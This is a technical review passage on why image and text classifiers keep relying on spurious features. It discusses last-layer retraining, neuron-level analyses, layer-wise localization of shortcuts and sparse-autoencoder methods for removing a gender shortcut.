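Networks trained from scratch provide better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on images with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture determined the label, and the digit on top was the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe recovered the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When it matched in all of them, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A probe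 could still recover the core feature accurately if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. So a network can learn a core feature without using it, but it may fail to learn the feature when the spurious one is much easier and always matches the label.

On the harder tasks of CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays, fine-tuning also made the core feature easier to decode from every pretrained model that Izmailov and colleagues tested.

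Retraining the last layer does not always stop a classifier from relying on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on images whose shape and texture suggested different objects, and it followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with uninformative textures raised this to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on those images reached 81.4%. Retraining the last layer therefore produced only about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network, and most of the preference for texture comes from the earlier layers.

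### Why retraining works

The two-score model offers a simple explanation, because the new last layer is trained on balanced data, where p is ½ and the best spurious weight is zero. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found that retraining greatly reduced the last-layer weights on spurious neurons relative to those on core neurons. They also found that retraining helped most early in training. In the model, the core part of the score is small at that stage, so the best spurious part is large.

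This explanation does not account for a 2023 report by LaBonte and others that retraining helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all training images in a class converge on the class average. Majority images dominate that average, so the original last layer would be biased. The held-out images would not have collapsed, so retraining on them could give a better boundary.

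The evidence did not support this idea. Within-class variation did not vanish on any of four standard datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On a dataset of toxic comments, a last layer retrained at a given ratio performed almost exactly like a whole network trained at that ratio. Retraining methods that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that were hard for the network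 to classify.

This result helps separate two possible reasons for persistence, memorisation and imbalance in the data. The network has not memorised the held-out images, so if memorisation in the earlier layers made the last layer favour the background, retraining it on those images should help even at the original p. It mostly didn't, which suggests that the imbalance itself makes the last layer favour the background. The test is less clear on Waterbirds, where the held-out set is 20% of the training data, or 959 images, few enough for a new last layer with 2,048 inputs to memorise.

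Qiu and colleagues, however, improved robustness by retraining on the original, unbalanced training data. They used a heavy L1 penalty, whereas Hill and colleagues used none. The two-score model may explain why this matters. Let the last layer give weight a to a core feature of size 1 and weight b to a spurious feature of size B, with an L1 penalty of strength κ on both. If b = 0, the best a satisfies 1/(1 + e^a) = κ. Increasing b from zero then lowers the loss at first at the rate B(2p − 1)κ but raises the penalty at the rate κ, so b stays at exactly zero whenever B(2p − 1) ≤ 1.

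At p = 0.95, an L1 penalty can therefore remove the shortcut without any balanced data, unless the spurious feature is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core one. Weight decay cannot do this, because its penalty has zero slope at b = 0. Real representations are more complicated than this model, but the model shows that the two experiments need not conflict.

### A harder case with skin images

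Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, they inserted patches into malignant images in the validation and test sets.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
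|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy, which Le and colleagues measure on malignant lesions without a patch, by 21 points. But before retraining, the network was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without patches, so it probably did not rely much on the inserted patches. Malignant lesions made up only 12% of the training images, and balancing the groups also balanced the classes. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the network classifying more lesions as malignant, which would also explain the errors on benign lesions without patches.

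The retrained classifier was also more accurate on images with patches than on images without them, in both classes. In the balanced set, the benign lesions had real patches and the malignant ones had inserted patches. The new last layer may have learned to tell real patches from inserted ones, in which case retraining introduced a new shortcut.

Heat maps of individual neurons showed that some responded only to patches and others only to lesions, but a third kind responded to the lesion until a patch appeared and then switched to the patch. Retraining kept some of these mixed neurons, which is a further reason for caution.

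### Separate neurons or mixed ones

The argument that separate neurons protect a shortcut is weaker if neurons mix the spurious and core features. A neuron that responds only to the spurious feature may receive no gradient towards the core feature, unlike one that responds to both. Qiu and colleagues found nearly separate groups of neurons for the two features on Waterbirds and CelebA, although the small overlap was about what chance would produce.

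Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, reached a different conclusion. They studied pretrained networks without fine-tuning them on Waterbirds, and they used both group labels and masks showing where the bird was in each training image. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly it responded to pixels on the bird and on the background. They then trained linear classifiers on different parts of the representation, with these results for a ResNet-50:

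| Input to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All neurons | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| 300 most bird-focused directions after a random rotation | 55.8% |
| Core part found by a linear autoencoder | 78.7% |
| The 20 main components of that core part | 81.7% |
| All neurons, with the classifier fitted on data with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

Choosing the best neurons closed only a third of the gap between the first and last rows, even with full knowledge of the spurious feature. The rotation, which preserves all the information but spreads it across neurons, removed the benefit of choosing neurons, so the original neurons must have been partly specialised.

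The autoencoder is a linear map that splits the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. Training it on group-balanced data, with a penalty on dependence between the bird and background parts, closed most of the gap. The two features are therefore mixed within neurons, but a linear map can largely separate them.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, take a middle position. They score each neuron by the share of its heat map that falls on the spurious region. In a ResNet-18 trained on skin images, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded mostly to the spurious patch, while many responded to both the patch and the rest of the image. They found no clear set of spurious neurons in a vision transformer, a network that compares all parts of an image with one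 another.

Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46% to 82% for the ResNet-18 and from 66% to 86% for the transformer. The average spurious score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42 in the ResNet-18 and did not change in the transformer. Retraining dropped many neurons, but not spurious ones in particular. Le and colleagues conclude that it works by changing how neurons combine.

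This is compatible with the finding by Qiu and colleagues that retraining cuts the weights on spurious neurons, because they compared the sizes of weights, while the average score describes which kinds of neurons remain. A good classifier may also need a spurious neuron to cancel the background that other neurons carry, as in the last row of the toy network's table.

### What explains the disagreement

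Pretraining is one possible explanation, since the clearest separation appears in Boolean networks trained from scratch. But the Waterbirds network in which Qiu and colleagues counted neurons was probably pretrained too, because their network trained from random weights failed to learn the birds. Fine-tuning could also separate features that pretraining had mixed. Le and colleagues still found many mixed neurons after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, but nobody has settled the question by applying the same measure before and after fine-tuning.

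Architecture explains part of the difference. Darbinyan and colleagues found partly specialised neurons in their two convolutional networks but little sign of them in DINOv2, a vision transformer. Le and colleagues found the same contrast using different networks and a different score.

The disagreement on Waterbirds is probably mostly due to a difference in measurement. Qiu and colleagues identified neurons by their weights in refitted last layers. When several neurons carry the same information, a sparse fit may keep only a few of them, so the fits for bird and background can select different neurons even if many neurons respond to both features. Heat maps can show directly that a neuron responds to both, although they give only a rough picture of what drives it. The small overlap between the neurons selected by the two fits is therefore compatible with the mixing that Darbinyan and colleagues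 found.

The way researchers fit a probe also affects its score. For a pretrained ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, Darbinyan and colleagues got 82.9% with balanced backgrounds, fitting the classifier on several thousand images without a penalty. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% using the Deep Feature Reweighting recipe, which includes an L1 penalty and averaging. The two groups also used different test images. The 5.3-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points that fine-tuning added, so comparing probe scores across papers can be misleading.

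The evidence that core and spurious features are carried by separate neurons is strong for small Boolean networks but weak for pretrained image classifiers. If many neurons in those classifiers carry both the core feature and the background, gradients that strengthen the core feature can also affect many of the neurons that carry the background. Separate neurons would then be a less convincing explanation for why the shortcut persists.

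### Warning signs without group labels

Probing for a known shortcut requires labels for that shortcut. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, look for warning signs that need only ordinary class labels. They treat the representations of all images in a class as a cloud of points and measure three properties of the clouds:

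- The effective dimension D measures roughly how many directions a cloud extends in, with more weight on the points that matter for classification.
- The effective radius R measures its spread around its centre.
- The utility Ψ, between 0 and 1, is low when training has compressed the cloud without making the classes correspondingly easier to separate.

For K classes, these combine into

N = K·D / (Ψ(1 + R^(−2))),

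where N is the number of dimensions needed for a linear classifier to have an even chance of separating the classes after a random projection. A smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it may also mean that the network uses too few features to cope with new data.

To test this, Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. All reached more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then fitted linear probes to the networks' representations of images from classes outside the training data. Low D and low Ψ on CIFAR-10 predicted poor performance on the new classes, while CIFAR-10 test accuracy was a weak predictor.

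They also compared older and newer versions of 20 pretrained architectures on nine other image datasets. Where the two geometric measures favoured one version, that version did better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The version with higher ImageNet accuracy did better only 37% of the time. The geometric measures were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons for the two largest vision transformers.

Chou and colleagues suggest that low D and Ψ reflect reliance on a few specialised features, as in shortcut learning, but they did not test this on data with known spurious groups. For corrupted images from the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

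The measures could even be misleading about a persistent shortcut. If a network represents both bird and background, the background adds variation within each class, so the class's representations may spread in more directions than if the network had erased the background. A high D could therefore partly reflect the spurious feature.

### What probes can say about persistence

Probes fitted at different points in training can show when a feature becomes predictable from a network's representations and whether it later becomes less so. Izmailov and colleagues fitted probes for spurious features in pretrained networks before and after training on each task. On Waterbirds, a probe could predict the background about as well before training on the task as after, when its worst-group accuracy was about 91%. That score therefore cannot show that training on Waterbirds encouraged the network to represent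 the background.

On CelebA, gender became harder to read during training in many of the networks. Similarly, in the Boolean runs by Qiu and colleagues, the spurious feature remained readable at high p but faded near p = 0.6. If the shortcut is the rule that women are blond and men are not, it is correct for only about 55% of the CelebA training images, compared with 95% for the background on Waterbirds. The resemblance to the Boolean runs is only suggestive, because CelebA's groups are very uneven, and the rule holds for 94% of blond people but only about half of the others.

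If a feature fades, the weights that carry it must still be changing after early learning. If a feature stays readable, using it may still lower the loss, the neurons that carry it may receive little gradient, or the feature may be unused but not removed by training. A probe score alone cannot distinguish these cases.

A network may still rely on a spurious feature that is fading from its representations. A probe for gender alone would have suggested that many of the CelebA networks Izmailov and colleagues tested were losing the shortcut. But before last-layer retraining, none of the networks exceeded 51% accuracy on its worst group. Some of the errors may have come from the shortage of blond people in the training data rather than from reliance on gender.

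## Swapping layers and activations to find where a shortcut sits

Probing a network's representations leaves the network unchanged. To find which layers make a network depend on a spurious feature, researchers have to replace part of the computation and see how the output changes. One method replaces blocks of layers during training, and another replaces activations while a trained network processes an image.

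### Splitting the added error

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compare a network trained on clean data, where the spurious feature does not predict the label, with one trained on skewed data, where it does. The network trained on skewed data makes more errors on a clean test set, and they ask which layers are responsible for the added error.

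In the simplest version, the network has two parts, an extractor (all layers but the last) and a classifier (the last layer). Each part can learn from clean data (C) or skewed data (S), which gives four networks. Write er(S, C) for the test error of a skewed extractor with a clean classifier, and so on. The added error, er(S, S) − er(C, C), splits in two ways:

[er(S, S) − er(C, S)] + [er(C, S) − er(C, C)]

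[er(S, S) − er(S, C)] + [er(S, C) − er(C, C)]

The first bracket of the upper line is spurious feature encoding. Both classifiers in it learned from skewed data, so the difference measures how much the skewed extractor increases a classifier's use of the spurious feature. The last bracket of the lower line is core feature forgetting. Both classifiers in it learned from clean data, so the difference measures how much useful core information the skewed extractor has lost. The other two brackets measure how much of the damage comes from the classifier.

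Here is an example with invented error rates:

| | Clean classifier | Skewed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean extractor | 4% | 6% |
| Skewed extractor | 9% | 24% |

The added error is 20 points. Encoding is 24 − 6 = 18 points and forgetting is 9 − 4 = 5 points. These sum to 23 rather than 20 because they come from different splits, so they are not shares of one total. A skewed classifier alone adds 2 points and a skewed extractor alone adds 5. The other 13 points appear only when both parts have learned from skewed data.

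### Training the networks in parallel

Tsoy and Konstantinov train a reference network and a mixed network side by side from the same starting weights. They do this because layers adapt to their neighbours during training, so pasting layers from one finished network into another would not give a fair comparison. At each step, the reference network learns from a clean batch and the mixed network from a skewed version of the same images. The reference network's weights then overwrite the blocks that the two networks share. The mixed network's other blocks keep what they learned from the skewed batch and adapt to their clean neighbours throughout training. Swapping the roles of clean and skewed data gives the opposite mixture.

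In the experiments, the spurious feature was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph in CIFAR-10, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA, where the label was hair colour. In the skewed sets, either 127 of every 128 images or 15 of every 16 were replaced with versions in which the spurious feature matched the label, so p was about 99% or between 94% and 97%, respectively.

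Tsoy and Konstantinov tested three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T) and a small vision transformer (DeiT-Ti). They divided each network into six blocks, with the final linear layer as the sixth, and ran each experiment five times. At the higher p, skewed training raised a pretrained ResNet-18's error from 4.3% to 25.3% on CIFAR-10 with the stronger watermark, from 2.1% to 18.2% on Waterbirds and from 5.9% to 19.4% on CelebA. These are average errors on clean test data, not worst-group errors.

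### What each block contributes

To locate encoding, they kept the first block clean, then the first two, and so on, while the later blocks learned from skewed data. Each step shows how much more of the added error disappears. To locate forgetting, they did the reverse, taking more and more of the early blocks from the skewed network and training the rest on clean data. The table gives the change at each step for the pretrained ResNet-18, as a percentage of the added error:

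| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
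| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. This order holds for all four architectures, but the encoding layers can be shallow only relative to the forgetting layers. In the ResNet-18, blocks 4 and 5 account for 61% to 88% of the encoding. The description fits better for the transformer on CIFAR-10, where blocks 2 and 3 account for 80%.

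Where encoding happens depends mainly on the task and the network. The watermark is encoded early and gender late, and convolutional networks generally encode the spurious feature later than the transformer does. Dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variation in where encoding happens according to the paper's introduction, but 83.8% according to its results section. Where forgetting happens in pretrained networks depends more on p and the optimiser, which explain 62.3% or 57.0% of the variation, again depending on the section. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, found that the pattern of the skew also matters, since patches on every image of a class affected deeper layers more than patches on only some.

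Networks trained from scratch made more errors under skew. On Waterbirds at the higher p, the ResNet-18's error rose from 7.1% to 36.7%. Forgetting again occurred mostly in the last blocks. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's first block contributed almost nothing to encoding after pretraining, but when the network was trained from scratch, it contributed 24% with the strong watermark and 75% with the weak one.

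### No single block accounts for the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov also took one block at a time from the clean network and trained the other five on skewed data. No single clean block removed all the added error. In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a clean fifth block removed 66% of it and a clean fourth block 46%. The shares of the six blocks sum to 144%, so they overlap. On CelebA, no single clean block removed more than about 12%. In VGG-11, a clean fifth block raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%, perhaps because the other blocks could not pass gender through it and began to mix gender with hair colour.

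One skewed block did little harm in a network otherwise trained on clean data. On CIFAR-10, it caused at most 10% of the added error. The other blocks can evidently compensate for it, so summing the effects of single blocks gives a poor estimate of the total effect.

### What "forgetting" in the last layer means

The high forgetting figures for block 6, the last linear layer, measure how much of the added error disappears when only that layer is trained on clean data, on top of a fully skewed extractor. They do not mean that the layer lost a representation of the bird, since it never stored one. For Waterbirds the figure is 67.0%, so retraining the layer would lower the ResNet-18's error from 18.2% to about 7.4%. Across the four pretrained architectures and three datasets, the figure ranges from 67% to 88%. Most of the core feature is therefore still available in the skewed representation,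 as last-layer retraining also suggests. Only the remaining 12% to 33% of the added error reflects losses that a new linear layer cannot repair.

The encoding figures for block 6 are close to zero outside CelebA. A last layer trained on skewed data on top of a clean extractor makes almost no extra errors and gains almost nothing from the shortcut. On CIFAR-10 images whose watermark always matched the label, a ResNet-18 trained this way had an error of 4.2%, the same as the fully clean network, while the fully skewed network had 0.3%. Using the watermark would have lowered the loss, but the extractor's features did not contain it in a form the last layer could readily use.

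For Waterbirds the explanation may be different. Probes can recover the background even from pretrained networks, so they could probably recover it from the clean extractor too. If so, the last layer still did not rely on the background enough to cause errors, even with p above 99%. The shortcut may have added little once the network had learned a strong core feature.

### Replacing activations where the cue sits

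Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, study persistence within a single forward pass. They train a classifier, freeze its weights, and follow the influence of a visual cue through the layers as the network processes one image. They do not test whether a shortcut survives more training.

For each image, they build a matched image without the cue. In Waterbirds, they switch the background between land and water and leave the bird's pixels unchanged. In UrbanCars, where the labels are city car and country car, they either change the background or remove an object that usually appears with one kind of car. They keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, so every cue in the analysis affects the output.

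They then run both images through the network and, at one layer, replace the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image. The remaining layers finish the computation. This is an interchange intervention confined to one region. They repeat it separately at 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

Two scores describe each layer. For a location u, let δ(u) be the difference between the activations for the two images. Locality is the share of the total difference that lies at the cue's original location:

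L = (sum of ‖δ(u)‖ over the cue's location) / (sum of ‖δ(u)‖ over all locations).

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the output that the replacement undoes. If z is the original score of the predicted class, z₀ its score for the image without the cue, and z₁ its score after the replacement, then

W = (z − z₁)/(z − z₀).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that z is 8 and z₀ is 5. If replacement at an early layer gives 5.3, W is 0.9, so the replacement removes nearly all of the cue's effect. If replacement at a late layer gives 7.7, W is 0.1, because the effect has already moved elsewhere.

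Wang and Lu call the loss of local control "evidence lock-in". It begins at the first of three consecutive layers with W at or below 0.20. They present locality as dropping to half its initial value or less before lock-in begins.

| | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (0 = first point, 1 = last) | Locality falls first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
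| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

In the transformer on Waterbirds, the median corresponds to about the seventh of 12 blocks. After that point, replacing the activations at background locations with those from a different background barely changes the answer.

### How much lock-in reveals

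Some of this follows from the design. A vision transformer of this kind normally computes its answer from a separate class token, which gathers information from the image tokens, and Wang and Lu never replace that token. Replacing image tokens after the last block cannot affect the answer, so W must eventually reach zero, and the informative result is how early it does.

The ResNet-50 result is more surprising. The network averages its final 7 × 7 grid of cells before the linear layer, so at the last block W is the share of the score change that comes from the replaced cells. The replacement covers every cell that is at least a quarter background. If W is below 0.20 at that block, cells that are more than three-quarters bird must account for more than 80% of the background's effect. Neurons over the bird can respond to its surroundings, but it would be remarkable for so much of the effect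 to come from these cells, and many images contain few of them. The figures for backgrounds in convolutional networks therefore need replication.

Wang and Lu found that replacing random regions, or using another background of the same type, did not reproduce the pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not remove it. They also compared two ways of choosing the new background on 2,312 pairs. The lock-in depths under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.79 and differed by a median of 11% of the network's depth. The exact depth therefore depends on the method, but images that lock in early under one tend to do so under the other.

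Lock-in also has practical consequences. Wang and Lu trained a module that reconstructs cue-free activations at the cue's location from the surrounding ones. They applied it at a single layer and measured worst-group accuracy with a ResNet-50:

| Layer at which the module acts | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 45.8% |
| Depth 0.10 | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Depth 0.50 | 90.3% | 72.1% |
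| Depth 0.92 | 81.9% | 61.7% |
| Chosen for each image | 93.1% | 76.0% |

Repairing late layers works less well than repairing middle layers, but still gives about two-fifths of the best gain on Waterbirds and half on UrbanCars. Part of that gain may come from the module's training, which also rewards correct labels. The method needs a mask that shows where the cue is, so it suits backgrounds and objects better than a feature such as gender.

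### Whether a spread-out shortcut is harder to remove

These results suggest that when a shortcut is spread over many layers, there is no single place where further training or a late repair could remove it, though the evidence supports only part of this claim.

Correcting one layer achieves little if the others can keep adjusting to biased data. The best support for this comes from two treatments of the last layer in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments. When the last layer came from the clean network and the earlier blocks learned from skewed data around it, that layer removed at most about 4% of the added error. When the last layer instead learned from clean data on top of a skewed extractor that did not adapt to it, it removed 67% to 88%. However, the parallel training ran from the start, so the experiments don't directly test what happens when biased training resumes after a repair.

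The same 67% to 88% is evidence against the claim about late repair, because most of the errors have a single place where a repair can act if clean data are available for it. In Wang and Lu's own comparison, last-layer retraining raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6% to 89.2%. Their evidence concerns a narrower kind of late repair that changes only the activations at the cue's original location, and they state that lock-in does not mean every other intervention would fail.

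Repairing a network at a late layer may leave some reliance on the shortcut. Wang and Lu measure the distance between a network's output probabilities and those for the image without the cue, and report the fraction that remains after a repair. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining left 0.63 of the original distance, compared with 0.15 for the module that chooses a layer for each image. The comparison is rough because the unmodified ResNet-50 is listed at 0.90, although by definition it should score almost exactly 1.

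The claim about further training has less support. Gradient descent updates every layer at each step, so it does not need a shortcut to be in one layer to change it. Neither group continued training to see whether the shortcut faded. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured pretrained networks at the end of a fixed schedule, 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds and 2 on CelebA, and Wang and Lu kept the weights frozen. There is therefore not yet enough evidence that being spread across layers is a separate reason shortcuts persist during training.

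The layer results are more useful for predicting which targeted remedies will work. Tsoy and Konstantinov raised or lowered the learning rate of individual blocks, or pairs of blocks, while training on skewed data. A regression on the encoding and forgetting scores, with indicators for the first and last blocks and for paired changes, explained 36% of the variation in success for higher rates and 54% for lower ones, but 7% or less for changes in weight decay. Because the scores vary so much between datasets and architectures, a recipe that protects the right layers in one network may not do so in another.

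How separate a shortcut is from the foreground evidence in the image may also matter. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training objectives that push networks to base their answers on the foreground, and finds that reliance is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from that evidence. A background behind a bird is easier to isolate than gender in a photograph of a face, where the gender cue overlaps with the hair.

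## Isolating spurious features with sparse autoencoders

Replacing the activations at one location works for a background, but a person's gender in a written biography may show in many words, and in many numbers of each word's representation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then remove individual directions, and they hope that some of these correspond to recognisable concepts, such as gender.

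### How training builds the dictionary

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, give the standard form. Let x be the representation of one word at one layer. The autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers, h, and uses it to build a copy of x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The loss uses no labels. Its first term is the reconstruction error. Its second term sums the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of W_D is fixed to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging W_D to match, without making h any sparser.

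Each dictionary feature consists of an entry of h, a row of W_E and a column of W_D. The row determines when the feature fires and how strongly, and the column is the direction the feature adds to the copy. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most. To ablate it, they subtract its contribution, the entry of h times its direction, from x.

This training does not guarantee one feature per concept. Take the toy network's representation (c, s), where c is +1 or −1 depending on the bird and s is +1 or −1 depending on the background. Entries of h cannot be negative, so a dictionary that separates bird from background needs four directions, one for each kind of bird and one for each background. Each image uses two of them, each with activation 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Another dictionary could have one direction for each combination of bird and background,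 such as (1, 1)/√2 for a waterbird on water. Each image would then use one direction with activation √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries copy x perfectly, so training favours the second, which has no feature for the background alone.

Real representations carry many concepts, and a dictionary is too small to give every combination its own direction. But the common combinations are the most useful to give a direction, and a spurious correlation makes some combinations common. *Feature Hedging* (2025) likewise reports that correlated features break autoencoders whose dictionaries are too narrow.

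### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionary features to remove a shortcut by hand, with a procedure called SHIFT. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the representation has dimensions.

The task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so p was 1 and the data contained no counterexamples. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's representations of these biographies and tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Then they did the following:

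1. They estimated how much setting each dictionary feature to zero would change the classifier's loss. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so they multiplied each feature's activation by the slope of the loss, averaged over ten points between the actual activation and zero. They kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. They read the texts on which each of the 67 features fired most, and the words whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for example, promoted language associated with women.
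3. They ablated the 55 features.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the original, fully correlated data.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender would match about 50% of the time.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
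| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly followed gender, although the representation contained enough information to identify the profession. Last-layer retraining showed much the same in image classifiers, but it needed data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. SHIFT used human judgement instead, which even gave better worst-group accuracy than choosing the features with the help of gender labels.

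The result of further training is the most relevant to persistence. With p at 1, putting more weight on gender always lowers the loss, so more training on the same data should not remove the shortcut. After the gender features were removed, further training on those data raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points and did not bring the shortcut back. What the classifier learned from the biased data therefore depended on which features the representation contained.

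The people judging the features had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for, which they would not in a real application. The experiment also covered only one pair of professions and one very small model. The shortcut was in a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the result does not show whether ablation would work as well if the whole network could adapt.

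### A score for removing spurious correlations

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, which later became part of SAEBench. They train a biased probe on data where the two concepts coincide and ablate the dictionary features that contribute most to gender. They then compute

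score = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base).

Here A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label in balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 1 means the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means it recovered none. For the professor and nurse classifier above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for SHIFT without further training, and 0.44 for ablating neurons.

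The SAEBench version replaces SHIFT's human judge with a second probe trained to predict the spurious label, so unlike SHIFT it requires labels for the shortcut. It ranks each dictionary feature by how closely the feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights, multiplied by how much more the feature fires on one class than the other, and ablates the top 5 to 500. It adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back unchanged, so only the chosen features are removed. The datasets pair professions (surgeons and psychologists, for example) with gender, and the product category of Amazon reviews with their sentiment.

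In their 2025 tests of more than 200 autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues found that most kinds scored worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that a larger dictionary splits a concept such as gender into many narrower features, so removing a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together. It scored best on the Gemma-2-2B model but had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

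*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports the score for a published autoencoder with 65,000 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The score was 0.174 after ablating ten features and 0.351 after ablating 500, so even ablating 500 features recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy, compared with 0.86 in the original demonstration. The 0.351 and 0.86 are not strictly comparable, because SHIFT used autoencoders at every layer and features that people had checked.

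### Problems with the score

Chanin, also a co-author of SAEBench, concludes that researchers should stop using the score. The score is noisy. With 500 ablated features, two autoencoders' scores have to differ by about 0.09 in a single run before the difference is reliable. A more serious problem is that the score can fall as the autoencoder trains. With 500 features it declined during training, and with ten it declined for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that the score rose with training on average, and they offered this as a check on the method. They tested a different layer and used a language model to filter out irrelevant features, so the two findings need not conflict.

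Chanin also built artificial representations from 16,384 known features, so the correct dictionary was known. With ten features ablated, the correct dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Across the trained dictionaries, the score's rank correlation with true quality was +0.65 with ten features ablated but −0.64 with 500.

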